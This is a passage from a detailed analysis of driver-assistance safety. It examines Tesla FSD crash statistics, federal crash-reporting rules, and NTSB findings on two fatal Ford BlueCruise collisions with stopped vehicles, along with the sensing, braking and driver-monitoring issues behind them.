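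Better software probably explains some of the sudden improvement, though new users and a change in where people used FSD could also have contributed. The figures don't show whether more training data or other changes to the network made version 13 better.

Tesla's headline figure can also change just because people use FSD on different roads. Motorhead reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36 percent in the November 2025 safety report to 42 percent in the October 2026 report. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would reduce the distance per major collision from about 5.1 million miles to 4.7 million. Motorhead says Tesla's reports now show a decline, but some decline would be expected even if FSD were as safe as before on every road.

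### The first results from European customers

In July 2026 Tesla released figures for customers in five European countries where FSD had recently become available. IT之家 reports no major collisions in 41.9 million kilometers on highways and six in 23.8 million kilometers on other roads. Tesla said FSD was 8.5 times as safe as manual driving on highways and 2.8 times as safe elsewhere.

According to EVANNEX, which sells Tesla parts, manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 429.3 million highway kilometers. At that rate, FSD would have had between eight and nine collisions over its highway mileage. Tesla's factor of 8.5 seems to count FSD's zero collisions as one. Allowing for chance, the true FSD rate could be anywhere from zero to about 43 percent of the manual rate, and even 43 percent would be a large difference.

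But the manual rate looks high. At 0.33 collisions per million miles, it is almost three times the 0.117 major collisions per million miles that Tesla's dossier gives for manual highway driving in Europe in 2025. Tesla may have counted different crashes in the two figures, or the five countries may differ from the rest of Europe. At the dossier's rate, FSD's mileage would produce about three collisions on average, and none about 5 percent of the time by chance.

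All these drivers were also new to FSD. If their attention slips with practice, as it did in studies of other Level 2 systems, their results may be worse in later months.

### Is it reckless to allow the system on any road?

Tesla's crash ratios don't consistently get worse on more complicated roads, although they should if the case for limits is right. FSD's advantage was largest on arterials and about as large on urban collectors as on highways. It was smallest on local roads, but the confidence intervals for local roads and highways overlap.

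Drivers could create this advantage by using FSD on easier miles, but the selection would have to be extreme to hide a serious danger. If FSD doubled the crash rate on urban collectors, the miles people drove with it would have to be about four times as safe to begin with as their manual miles on the same class of road. That is almost as large as the difference between highways and local roads in manual driving. If FSD had no effect, those miles would only have to be twice as safe. Tesla's data are therefore hard to reconcile with FSD greatly increasing airbag crashes in cities, but they don't establish that it prevents them.

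If the ratios did reflect the effect of FSD, most of the benefit would come from roads where a highway-only system doesn't work. Over the ten months, drivers would have avoided about 115 major collisions on highways and 255 elsewhere.

Tests by Tesla's engineering drivers in Europe are less reassuring. Tesla trained these drivers to give the system as little input as possible, and compared how often automatic emergency braking activated in their cars and in cars that customers drove manually. With FSD, the rate was 92 percent lower on highways and 70 percent lower on urban collector roads, but 4 percent higher on local roads. Among North American customers, the rate on local roads was 84 percent lower with FSD.

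This pattern fits the case for limiting where the system operates, and it appeared in a setting where drivers helped less. The evidence is weak because it comes from only 37 emergency braking activations in 54,000 miles on local roads, over several software versions. Emergency braking is also an imperfect measure of danger. One possible explanation is that FSD needs more help on residential streets and North American customers provide it.

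Tesla also reports no collisions "due to FSD performance" in about a million miles of European engineering tests. Manual driving on the same roads would produce an average of only about 0.25 major collisions over that distance, so the result provides almost no evidence about crash risk.

Tesla's measures probably miss many of the city crashes that matter most, because hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car. A 2,000-kilogram car that hits an 80-kilogram person at 50 km/h loses about 2 km/h, well below the threshold for a minor collision, and its airbags may not go off. Tesla acknowledges in its method note that some fatal crashes don't set off the airbags or are hard to detect. Judging the risk to people outside the car would require Tesla to publish injuries to pedestrians and cyclists separately.

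### Why the figures can't rank Tesla, GM and Ford

No comparable crash rates for Super Cruise or BlueCruise appear to be public. Koopman cites GM's claim of zero at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles, but this can't be compared with Tesla's figures, which count airbag crashes regardless of fault. At FSD's highway rate, about 82 such crashes would occur over that distance.

Tesla's figure of 5.5 million miles includes city streets, so it would be a poor benchmark for GM and Ford even if they published airbag crashes. FSD's highway figure, about 8.5 million miles per major collision, is a closer comparison. But Super Cruise's network includes undivided highways, the companies sell different cars to different drivers, and their airbags may deploy at different impact severities.

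A fairer comparison would measure each system against manual driving in the same company's cars. GM and Ford would have to report airbag crashes and miles with hands-free driving on and off, in the same models and on the same roads, using the same time window as Tesla. The ratio of each system's crash rate to the manual rate could then be compared with FSD's 0.55 on highways, allowing for the traffic and weather in which drivers choose to use each system.

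## Why federal crash reports cannot rank the systems

Since 2021, carmakers have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on during the crash or shortly before it. NHTSA publishes most of what they submit, so Tesla, GM and Ford appear in one dataset under the same rules. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports and Ford filed 35.

Tesla has reported 70 times as many crashes as Ford, but each company's total depends on how far its customers drive with the system on, how often they crash per mile, and how many of those crashes the company learns about. Only the crash rate per mile measures safety, and it can't be calculated from the reports alone.

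### Which crashes count

The rule is known as the Standing General Order. Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the maker of a Level 2 car must report a crash on a US public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if at least one of these things happened:

- Someone died.
- Someone went to a hospital for treatment.
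- A vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcyclist or another person outside a car.
- An airbag deployed in any of the vehicles.

Whether a company has to report a crash doesn't depend on who was at fault. If a driver runs into the back of a Tesla waiting at a traffic light with FSD on, and the other car's airbag deploys, Tesla has to report it.

Until June 2025, a crash also qualified if a vehicle had to be towed. The 2025 amendment dropped that criterion for Level 2 cars but kept it for cars with higher levels of automation. Totals that span the change mix two definitions, and a drop in reports after June 2025 would not necessarily mean fewer crashes. The amendment also gave makers five days to report any qualifying crash. Previously, they had one day to report crashes involving a death, a hospital visit or a person outside a car.

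A maker's duty to report starts when it learns of the crash, whether from the car, the customer, a newspaper or a lawsuit. It must report even if it hasn't confirmed the details, and can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation. But makers have to report only the crashes they know about, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

### The totals for each maker

The NTSB reviewed the reports through December 2025. Nine makers had filed fewer than 10, eight had filed between 10 and 31, one had filed 60 and another 99. Tesla accounted for about 85 percent of the total. Ford has 35 reports in NHTSA's archived files but 31 on the agency's website, probably because NHTSA decided that some didn't qualify.

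The NTSB gives no separate figure for GM. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* lists 273 reports for Tesla, 90 for Honda and its Acura brand, 5 for Ford and 2 for Cadillac in the first batch of data, which ran to mid-May 2022. Honda already had 90 by then, so it is probably the maker with 99 reports. If so, GM had filed no more than 60 by the end of 2025.

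Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, gives a much higher Tesla total of nearly 4,000 crashes by September 2026. To reach that total from 2,439, Tesla would have had to file about four times as many reports a month in 2026 as its earlier average. Lambert does describe record-high months, but some of the gap may come from counting the same crash more than once, since makers file updated versions of their reports.

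### Why Tesla hears about more of its crashes

Tesla's cars send data to the company over a wireless connection, a technology known as telematics. According to the NTSB, 83 percent of Tesla's reports list telematics as how the company learned of the crash. Tesla's cars account for 95 percent of all reports that came from telematics.

Without the reports that came from telematics, Tesla would have about 415 reports and all the other makers together about 325, so Tesla's share would fall from 85 percent to 56 percent. This rough estimate somewhat overstates the effect of telematics, because Tesla would have heard about some of those crashes from customers or the police anyway.

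Ford's cars also send data to the company (telematics), but Ford didn't design its programs to detect crashes, and the data don't include whether an airbag deployed. Telematics is the listed source for only two of Ford's 35 reports. One covers a crash during Ford's own testing of a system in development, and the other covers a crash that the driver told Ford about, according to its description. Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16 reports.

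Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the fatal Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. The Mach-E in Philadelphia had automatically called 911, but the crash data it sent to Ford didn't show whether BlueCruise was on.

Ford went a month without learning of a fatal crash, so it could easily never hear about one in which an airbag deployed but no one was seriously hurt. The NTSB concluded that the federal data probably undercount Level 2 crashes. GM may be better placed than Ford to learn of crashes, since its cars can report them automatically through OnStar. But in the 2022 crash study of Super Cruise, the one crash during or near hands-free driving didn't trigger a notification.

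The order therefore makes a company that detects crashes well look worse than one that detects them poorly. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their makers of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) has urged NHTSA to make sure no serious crash goes unreported "simply because of how a manufacturer chooses to access its vehicle data."

### Dividing by cars or miles

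Reports per car can't rank the systems either, because they don't show how much owners used the systems or how many crashes Honda never heard about. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Tesla had about 830,000 cars with driver assistance on US roads when it filed its first 273 reports, while Honda had about six million. That works out to 329 reports per million cars for Tesla and 15 for Honda, a ratio of 22 to 1.

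Makers don't have to report mileage either, and NHTSA doesn't adjust the crash totals for it. According to company announcements, Tesla's FSD had covered about 6.5 billion miles around the end of 2025, and Ford's BlueCruise about 600 million. That difference alone would give Tesla about 11 times as many reports as Ford if their crash rates and crash detection were the same.

A gap of six to seven times remains. Tesla's total includes Autopilot crashes, but the 6.5 billion miles don't include Autopilot driving. Many of FSD's miles are on city streets, where crashes are more common anyway. If Ford learned of only one in six of its reportable crashes, that alone would nearly close the gap. These explanations could account for the whole gap, or there could still be a real difference in safety, in either direction.

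### How little two fatal crashes can show

Makers are less likely to miss fatal crashes, so comparing only those might seem fairer. Ford's 35 reports include three fatal crashes. In two of them, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, Mach-Es with hands-free BlueCruise on hit stopped vehicles. The third involved a 2021 F-150 pickup.

Judging whether two fatal hands-free crashes are many or few requires mileage from the same period as the crash reports. Ford's billion-mile figure is unsuitable because it dates from the fall of 2026. The worldwide total of "600+ million miles" in Ford's summary of 2025 fits much better, although it includes driving outside the United States, which the order doesn't cover.

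At the 2024 interstate rate of 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles, 600 million miles of driving would result in about 3.4 deaths. Some crashes kill more than one person, so that means around three fatal crashes. Three is probably too low a benchmark, because the national total counts a two-car crash once even though both cars were involved. If fatal interstate crashes involve 1.5 vehicles on average, cars driving 600 million miles would be in four or five of them.

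Two crashes is below both benchmarks, but chance could easily explain the difference. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given average. When the count is two, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.2 to 7.2. An average of 0.2 would produce two or more crashes only about 2.5 percent of the time, and an average of 7.2 would produce two or fewer about as often.

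| | Fatal crashes over 600 million miles |
|---|---|
| Reported with hands-free BlueCruise | 2 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.2–7.2 |
| Expected at the interstate rate | About 3 |
| Expected, allowing for 1.5 vehicles per crash | 4 or 5 |

Against a benchmark of three, BlueCruise's fatal crash rate could be less than a tenth of the interstate average or more than double it. The average is also a rough comparison because it includes older cars and driving in weather in which drivers might not use BlueCruise.

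Small changes to the inputs greatly change the result. With one billion miles as the denominator, the expected number of fatal crashes would be about five, and BlueCruise would seem to have prevented 60 percent of them. Much of that apparent benefit would come from including miles driven in 2026 but not that year's crashes. Adding the F-150 crash, or one fatal crash that Ford never heard about, would raise the count to three, with an interval of 0.6 to 8.8.

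Settling the question would take far more driving. Even if BlueCruise halved the rate of fatal crashes and Ford learned of every one, BlueCruise would have to cover about 5 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

### What "engaged" means

A system reported as engaged may not have been driving when the car crashed. The driver may have taken over in the 30 seconds before the crash, and NHTSA also counts failed attempts to switch the system on as engagement.

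In both of GM's first two reports, the driver had overridden Super Cruise shortly before the crash, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022). Most of the Honda reports it examined described events that had little to do with driver assistance, such as another driver hitting the Honda at an intersection.

A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, shows how misleading the word can be. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. It went straight through the intersection where the street ended and drivers had to turn right, then hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on.

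The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that the driver had engaged FSD. But data from the car showed that he had overridden it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. This is compatible with the driver's account, and the crash meets the federal criteria even though he overrode the software.

The Katy crash is a weak argument for restricting where these systems work. Neither Super Cruise nor BlueCruise allows hands-free driving on a street like that, but the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, and a driver can floor the accelerator on any road, with or without automation. The NTSB is still investigating the cause, however, and has not explained why the driver pressed the pedal.

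### What Tesla withholds

For most makers, the written account of the crash, called the narrative, can help outsiders distinguish a case like Katy from a software failure. NHTSA lets makers claim confidentiality for the narrative, the version of the system, and whether the car was within its operational design domain (the roads and conditions the system is designed for). Lambert found that Tesla withholds all three in nearly every report, including 99.9 percent of its narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs.

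According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a redaction mark shows only that the maker has claimed confidentiality, so the agency may not have ruled on Tesla's claims. NHTSA also tells makers to limit such claims to specific information that qualifies for protection.

Without the version, the public can't tell whether a Tesla was using Autopilot or FSD. News coverage has the same problem. The headline of a November 2026 article, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), doesn't specify which system was engaged. Tesla's 2,439 reports therefore don't provide an FSD crash count to compare with one for Super Cruise or BlueCruise.

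The missing information about the operational design domain matters most for the debate over limiting which roads these systems can be used on. If many Autopilot crashes happened outside the conditions Tesla designed it for, that would be good evidence for a geofence. The public files include the type of road, which helps, but they leave out Tesla's judgment of whether the system was designed to be used there.

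Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two cases in which the narrative would be especially useful. In both, a Tesla was stationary in a traffic lane with driver assistance reported as engaged. The car may have stopped as designed because its driver wasn't responding, the software may have braked for no good reason, or the driver may have braked. Each explanation would point to a different safety problem, but Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops.

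Lambert has tried to fill the gaps by matching the remaining details, such as the city, month, vehicle and time, with local news reports. This can identify a crash and the people involved, but it usually can't show what the software was doing.

NHTSA receives the full reports, so Tesla's redactions limit outside researchers much more than they limit the regulator. Its staff are still careful about what they infer from such data. Espeland (2026), an NHTSA analyst, presented a review of 1,493 crashes involving Level 4 and 5 cars with the caution that "no safety claims are being made." NHTSA mainly uses the reports to choose crashes for closer study. It may then inspect the car and the crash site or require the maker to hand over more data.

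## Crashes into stopped vehicles

Crash investigators examine few cases, but they can reconstruct what the car and driver did second by second. In both fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle in its lane at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. Both Fords were on Blue Zone highways in dry weather, with current maps and active gaze monitoring, so the crashes show how a system restricted to mapped highways can fail on the roads Ford chose for it.

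### Why a stopped car is hard to detect

Radar measures an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return, and its relative speed from the change in the echo's frequency. A truck moving at 55 mph stands out to the radar of a car behind it moving at 75 mph, because nothing fixed to the ground approaches at only 20 mph. A stopped car approaches at 75 mph, as fast as road signs, guardrails and bridges do. Car radar is also often poor at judging height, so the echo from an overhead bridge can resemble the echo from a car stopped on the road below. According to the NTSB, manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected.

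The camera then has to confirm that the object is a vehicle in the car's path. At night, a stopped car several hundred feet away is a small, dark shape, perhaps with two lights, and a car moving at 75 mph covers 110 feet every second. The 2022 Mach-E combines its camera and radar data and gives each detection a confidence score from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking requires a score of 5, while the forward collision warning, a chime with a message on the instrument panel, requires less certainty.

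Carmakers set a high threshold for braking because a sudden stop for a harmless object can cause a crash with the vehicle behind. Even a small error rate can produce many false stops, since a car passes far more signs and bridges than stopped vehicles. For example, suppose a car passes two signs or bridges every mile and mistakes one in 100,000 for a stopped vehicle, while a real stopped vehicle blocks its lane once every 100,000 miles. Even if the car detects every stopped vehicle, it will brake for signs and bridges twice as often as for stopped vehicles. Engineers can raise the threshold to prevent most false stops, but the car will then miss some stopped vehicles.

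Ford designed the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Ford defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never registered as moving, so cruise control can still respond if the car ahead brakes to a halt while the sensors are tracking it. If that car stopped before it came into range, only emergency braking or the driver can prevent a crash.

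Emergency braking has no such cut-off. But Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current radar-camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like those of the two crashes, which happened at high speed in the dark.

Owners could not have learned all this from the manual. It warns about unlit vehicles at night and says forward vehicle detection works up to the car's top speed, but it omits that cruise control won't respond to stopped vehicles above 65 mph. Ford's geofence confines hands-free driving to limited-access highways, where traffic often moves faster than that.

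### San Antonio, February 24, 2024

The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford's driver was following navigation directions to a charging station on his way home to Houston. A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped in the center lane. The NTSB couldn't establish why, but the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, killing the Honda's driver.

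An attentive driver would have had time to react. The road was straight and lit, traffic was light, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet away, a distance the Ford would cover in about 12 seconds. Some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford noticed the Honda in time to move into the right lane. Her estimates of the time between her lane change and the crash ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

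In the last 5 seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the center screen for 4 seconds and at the road for 1. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." His three looks at the screen lasted 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the alert timer, so the car gave no warning in those 5 seconds and recorded him as attentive.

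People can easily miss something unexpected in such short glances. The NTSB cites experiments in which people watched brief clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, viewers could usually spot it in less than half a second. In a study where only 1 percent of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed it 57 percent of the time.

Drivers recognize a stopped car on a clear road mainly by its apparent growth. For a driver approaching at 75 mph from 1,300 feet, the car takes about 6 seconds to double in apparent size and 3 more to double again. Its apparent size barely changes during a 0.4-second glance unless the car is very close.

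The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the driver relied too heavily on BlueCruise, became distracted, likely by the navigation system, and failed to respond. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors.

The module that should have stored what the car's sensors detected recorded nothing from the crash. Data from other modules show only that emergency braking was enabled and that the car never requested it.

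### Would the European glance rule have helped?

Ford's system alerted the San Antonio driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each alert meant that he had looked away continuously for either 5 or 8 seconds, but the data don't show which. He also looked away for 4 of the final 5 seconds, so the NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP's limit for repeated glances is 10 seconds away in any 30.

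That range is too high for a strict 30-second window. The first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so only the last second of the glance that triggered it fell inside the window. The known glances inside the window total 10 to 13 seconds. This still reaches the European limit, and other glances between the alerts could have added to the total.

It is less certain that the rule would have produced a useful warning. The count restarts after the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds, and the data don't show whether he did between the two alerts. If he didn't, the car would have warned him 8 to 14 seconds before the crash, at the same time as Ford's second alert or slightly earlier. If he did, the count might have reached 10 only in the last few seconds, or not at all.

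Ford's second alert came when the Honda was almost 900 feet ahead, early enough for the driver to avoid the crash. He must have looked up at least briefly, because no alert was active in the last 5 seconds, but then he looked back at the screen. A system that required a 2-second look at the road would have given him a better chance of noticing that the Honda wasn't moving.

### Philadelphia, March 3, 2024

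Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out.

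They had stopped in a long-term work zone, where the speed limit had dropped from 55 mph to 45. Signs at four places in the last mile gave the lower limit, but Ford's map still listed 55. The lanes were narrower than usual but still wide enough for BlueCruise, so it stayed in hands-free mode.

The Ford's driver was impaired and probably using her phone. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and a blood test also detected cannabis. A cabin camera image taken 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object that looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. For the last 5 seconds, the car classified her gaze as on the road, with high confidence. The same type of camera produced the same error when the NTSB later tested it with a phone held in that position.

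The driver had been in hands-free mode for less than 90 seconds. Long, monotonous driving therefore can't explain her inattention, although it may explain other drivers'.

Unlike the car in San Antonio, this Ford recorded what its sensors detected. The table gives the main readings. Distances to the Elantra up to the last half-second before the crash were calculated from the Ford's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Vehicle recorded ahead |
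|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | 209 to 188 feet | A moving vehicle, farther away and to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 167 to 63 feet | None |
| 0.4 | 49 feet | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | 26 feet to contact | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0; the car requests a collision warning |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had been ahead of the Ford in the left lane. Its driver swerved around the Elantra, lost control and hit the barriers. The camera never detected a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection of the Elantra most likely came from the radar. The crash illustrates the sensing problem, in which the radar picks up something stationary, the camera doesn't confirm it, and the system doesn't brake.

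The Genesis may also have blocked the driver's view until shortly before the crash. The module saved data for only the 2 seconds before impact, so investigators couldn't tell when the Genesis had changed lanes. With nothing in the way, the Elantra would have been visible for about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed, or almost 8 seconds at the posted limit.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by her phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It also found that her speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed-limiting function with BlueCruise contributed to the crash.

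### What braking can do at highway speed

The NTSB calculated what emergency braking could have achieved, using an example that assumes a dry, level road, braking at 1 g (about the hardest a car like the Mach-E can brake), and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. At 62 mph, the car needs 146 feet to stop. At 74 mph, if it starts braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle, it hits that vehicle at about 39 mph.

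A car that starts only 12 mph faster is still moving at 39 mph because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the 0.2-second delay is left out, the distance that stops a car from 62 mph takes 62² off the square of any higher starting speed:

√(74² − 62²) ≈ 40 mph

A car initially traveling at 80 mph, the limit for hands-free BlueCruise, would hit the stopped vehicle at about 51 mph, and one initially traveling at 113 mph, the limit for hands-required mode, would hit it at about 94 mph.

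Slowing from 74 to 39 mph before impact would still cut the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash from about 76 percent to below 1 percent, according to research cited by the NTSB. Under the NTSB's braking assumptions, a car needs about 205 feet to stop from 74 mph, so braking roughly half a second sooner than in the 39 mph case would avoid the collision.

In the Philadelphia crash, the Elantra was about 209 feet away 2 seconds before impact, and the Ford needed about 190 feet to stop. Full braking at that moment would have narrowly prevented the crash, but by the time the sensors registered the Elantra, full braking would have reduced the impact speed by only about 6 mph.

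NHTSA issued a standard for emergency braking, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. According to the NTSB, new passenger cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard sets no minimum speed reduction. Cars must also avoid pedestrians at up to 45.4 mph. The NTSB says the requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights.

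A car that meets the standard could still hit a stopped vehicle hard at the speeds of the two BlueCruise crashes, but at 45 mph, the limit in the Philadelphia work zone, it would have to stop in time. The standard is still much tougher than the US tests the 2022 Mach-E did well in. NHTSA's rating program and IIHS tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle only up to 25 mph. Euro NCAP tested it up to about 50 mph.

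NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets a compliance deadline of September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. That deadline may change. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect, or in what form.

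### The recommendations to Ford and its reply

The NTSB asked Ford to make these changes in new vehicles:

- Warn drivers about short glances away that add up over a longer period.
- Distinguish a look at the road from a look at something in front of it, such as a phone.
- Time the alerts to keep drivers' eyes off the road for as short a time as possible, and use more than one kind of signal.
- Require automatic emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is on.
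- Restrict how far above the speed limit the car will cruise, taking into account the system's abilities, the traffic and the road.

The speed recommendation would probably have mattered most in Philadelphia. The driver had apparently not turned on Ford's function that follows posted limits. Even with it on, drivers can set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit, so the Ford could still have entered the work zone at 65 mph. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

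The rule on repeated glances is more relevant to the San Antonio crash, where the car was only about 5 mph over the limit. Keeping emergency braking on would not have changed either crash, because it was already on in both cars, but it would protect other drivers who would otherwise switch it off and then rely on BlueCruise.

Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and noted that one of the Mach-E drivers was impaired by alcohol, according to Shepardson's report for Reuters. Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", ArcaMax reported.

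Mast's statement is a weak defense because the features that left the drivers unprotected were working as Ford had designed them. The alert timer reset after a brief glance, and above 65 mph, cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles. One module did fail to record the San Antonio crash, but that didn't cause it. Shepardson also reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise.

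In a separate inquiry, NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash. Those totals include Fords the agency used for comparison, so they do not show how often BlueCruise failed to stop.

Ford is planning a more capable BlueCruise. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the second generation will drive from on-ramp to off-ramp, through merges and interchanges, and prepare for door-to-door driving. If drivers rely on it more as a result, detecting stopped vehicles will become even more important.

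### Tesla's crashes with stopped vehicles

Teslas have hit stationary objects too. On January 22, 2018, a Tesla with driver assistance on hit a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California. Emergency vehicles are especially at risk of this kind of crash because their crews often park in traffic lanes to protect people at a crash scene. Two months later, a Tesla in Mountain View, California, hit a crash attenuator, a cushion at the end of a highway barrier, after its driver had been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB found that both drivers were inattentive because they relied too much on automation.

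When Joshua Brown died in a 2016 crash in Florida, Tesla monitored attention through steering torque. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. The Mach-Es monitored their drivers' gaze, which is a much more direct way to check attention, but the drivers still failed to respond. Gaze monitoring is therefore not enough to prevent this type of crash, though these cases can't show how much it reduces the risk.

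In two other fatal crashes, the Tesla was the stopped vehicle. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* described both in September 2026, drawing on Electrek's work with Tesla's redacted reports. On October 6, 2025, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the center lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, and another vehicle hit it. At 3 a.m. on October 31, a Ford F-350 pickup hit a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A Level 2 system had apparently been on shortly before each impact, but the public reports don't include the reason the cars stopped.

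If the software braked for a harmless object, the deaths illustrate the danger that led Ford to limit its cruise control above 65 mph. Making a car brake more readily for possible obstacles could prevent crashes like the one in San Antonio but cause more crashes like these.

The GM, Ford and Tesla systems all slow or stop the car if the driver never responds. This may protect the people inside, but following cars have trouble detecting a car stopped in a highway lane. Moving to the shoulder first would reduce the danger, but the car would have to change lanes without a driver checking that the way was clear.

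### Whether cameras alone change the problem

FSD (Supervised) detects vehicles with cameras, so it doesn't have to filter out radar echoes from signs and bridges or wait for a second sensor to confirm a detection. Its neural network also learns from human driving, which can include examples of drivers slowing down or changing lanes for stopped vehicles. In principle, FSD could respond earlier and more smoothly than a separate emergency braking system.

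However, the network still has to identify distant stopped vehicles from the images, and it can brake for nothing or miss a real obstacle. Darkness and glare make this harder, and there is no radar to help. In Philadelphia, it was the camera that never detected a threat. Ford's camera and software differ from Tesla's, so FSD might have done better, but leaving out the radar would not by itself have solved the problem.

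CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the agency expanded its inquiry into FSD in reduced visibility after nine crashes, and that Tesla's update might have prevented only three of them. These crashes are evidence of a weakness in the camera system, but not specifically of trouble with stopped vehicles.

Tesla's crash rates don't show how well FSD avoids stopped vehicles either, because they combine every type of crash. FSD could be much better than people at staying in its lane and still be worse at stopping for a parked fire truck. Tesla could make this comparison possible by publishing how often its cars hit stationary vehicles, with FSD on and off, by day and at night.

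Super Cruise, like BlueCruise, uses a camera and radar, so GM faces the same sensing problem, although it may have chosen different braking thresholds. The Level 2 crashes that the NTSB discusses all involved Teslas or Fords, but this is weak evidence in Super Cruise's favor because the agency investigates very few crashes. The one crash during or near hands-free driving in the 2022 Super Cruise study was also a collision with the vehicle ahead, though the system's role in it is unclear.

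### What mapping and gaze monitoring prevented

The NTSB considers Ford's geofence beneficial because it keeps hands-free driving off roads the system wasn't designed for. But the geofence didn't protect against vehicles stopped on an approved highway. A more current map could have given the Philadelphia car the right speed limit, but the car would have slowed only if its speed-limiting function had been on.

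Gaze monitoring interrupted the drivers' distraction but didn't keep their attention on the road. The two cars gave three alerts in the 30 seconds before the crashes, and the drivers looked up, or at least toward the windshield, after each one. In the last 5 seconds, the monitors classed both drivers as attentive. Ford's camera also couldn't detect that the Philadelphia driver was drunk.

Fatal crashes can't show how often gaze monitoring works, because investigators rarely hear about drivers who look up when a chime sounds and steer around a stopped car. But the two BlueCruise crashes show that a car can meet all of Ford's conditions for hands-free driving and still hit a stopped vehicle at full speed.

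## What regulators found about road limits and driver monitoring

The NTSB asked carmakers for road limits and better driver monitoring more than six years before the BlueCruise crashes. In 2017, after investigating Joshua Brown's death near Williston, Florida, it recommended that Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo restrict each Level 2 system to the conditions it was designed for. It also recommended that they find a better way than steering torque to sense whether the driver is engaged. GM was not among the six, but it launched Super Cruise the same year with a geofence and an eye-tracking camera.

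Brown's crash supported both recommendations, because he was using Autopilot on a road with cross traffic and the car let him keep his hands off the wheel for most of the drive. In two later fatal Tesla crashes, only one of the two safeguards would have helped much.

On March 1, 2019, a Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, hit a truck that was crossing the highway, much as Brown's car had. The driver had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before the impact. That left little time for any monitor to detect that he wasn't watching, but a geofence that excluded roads with cross traffic would have stopped Autopilot from starting.

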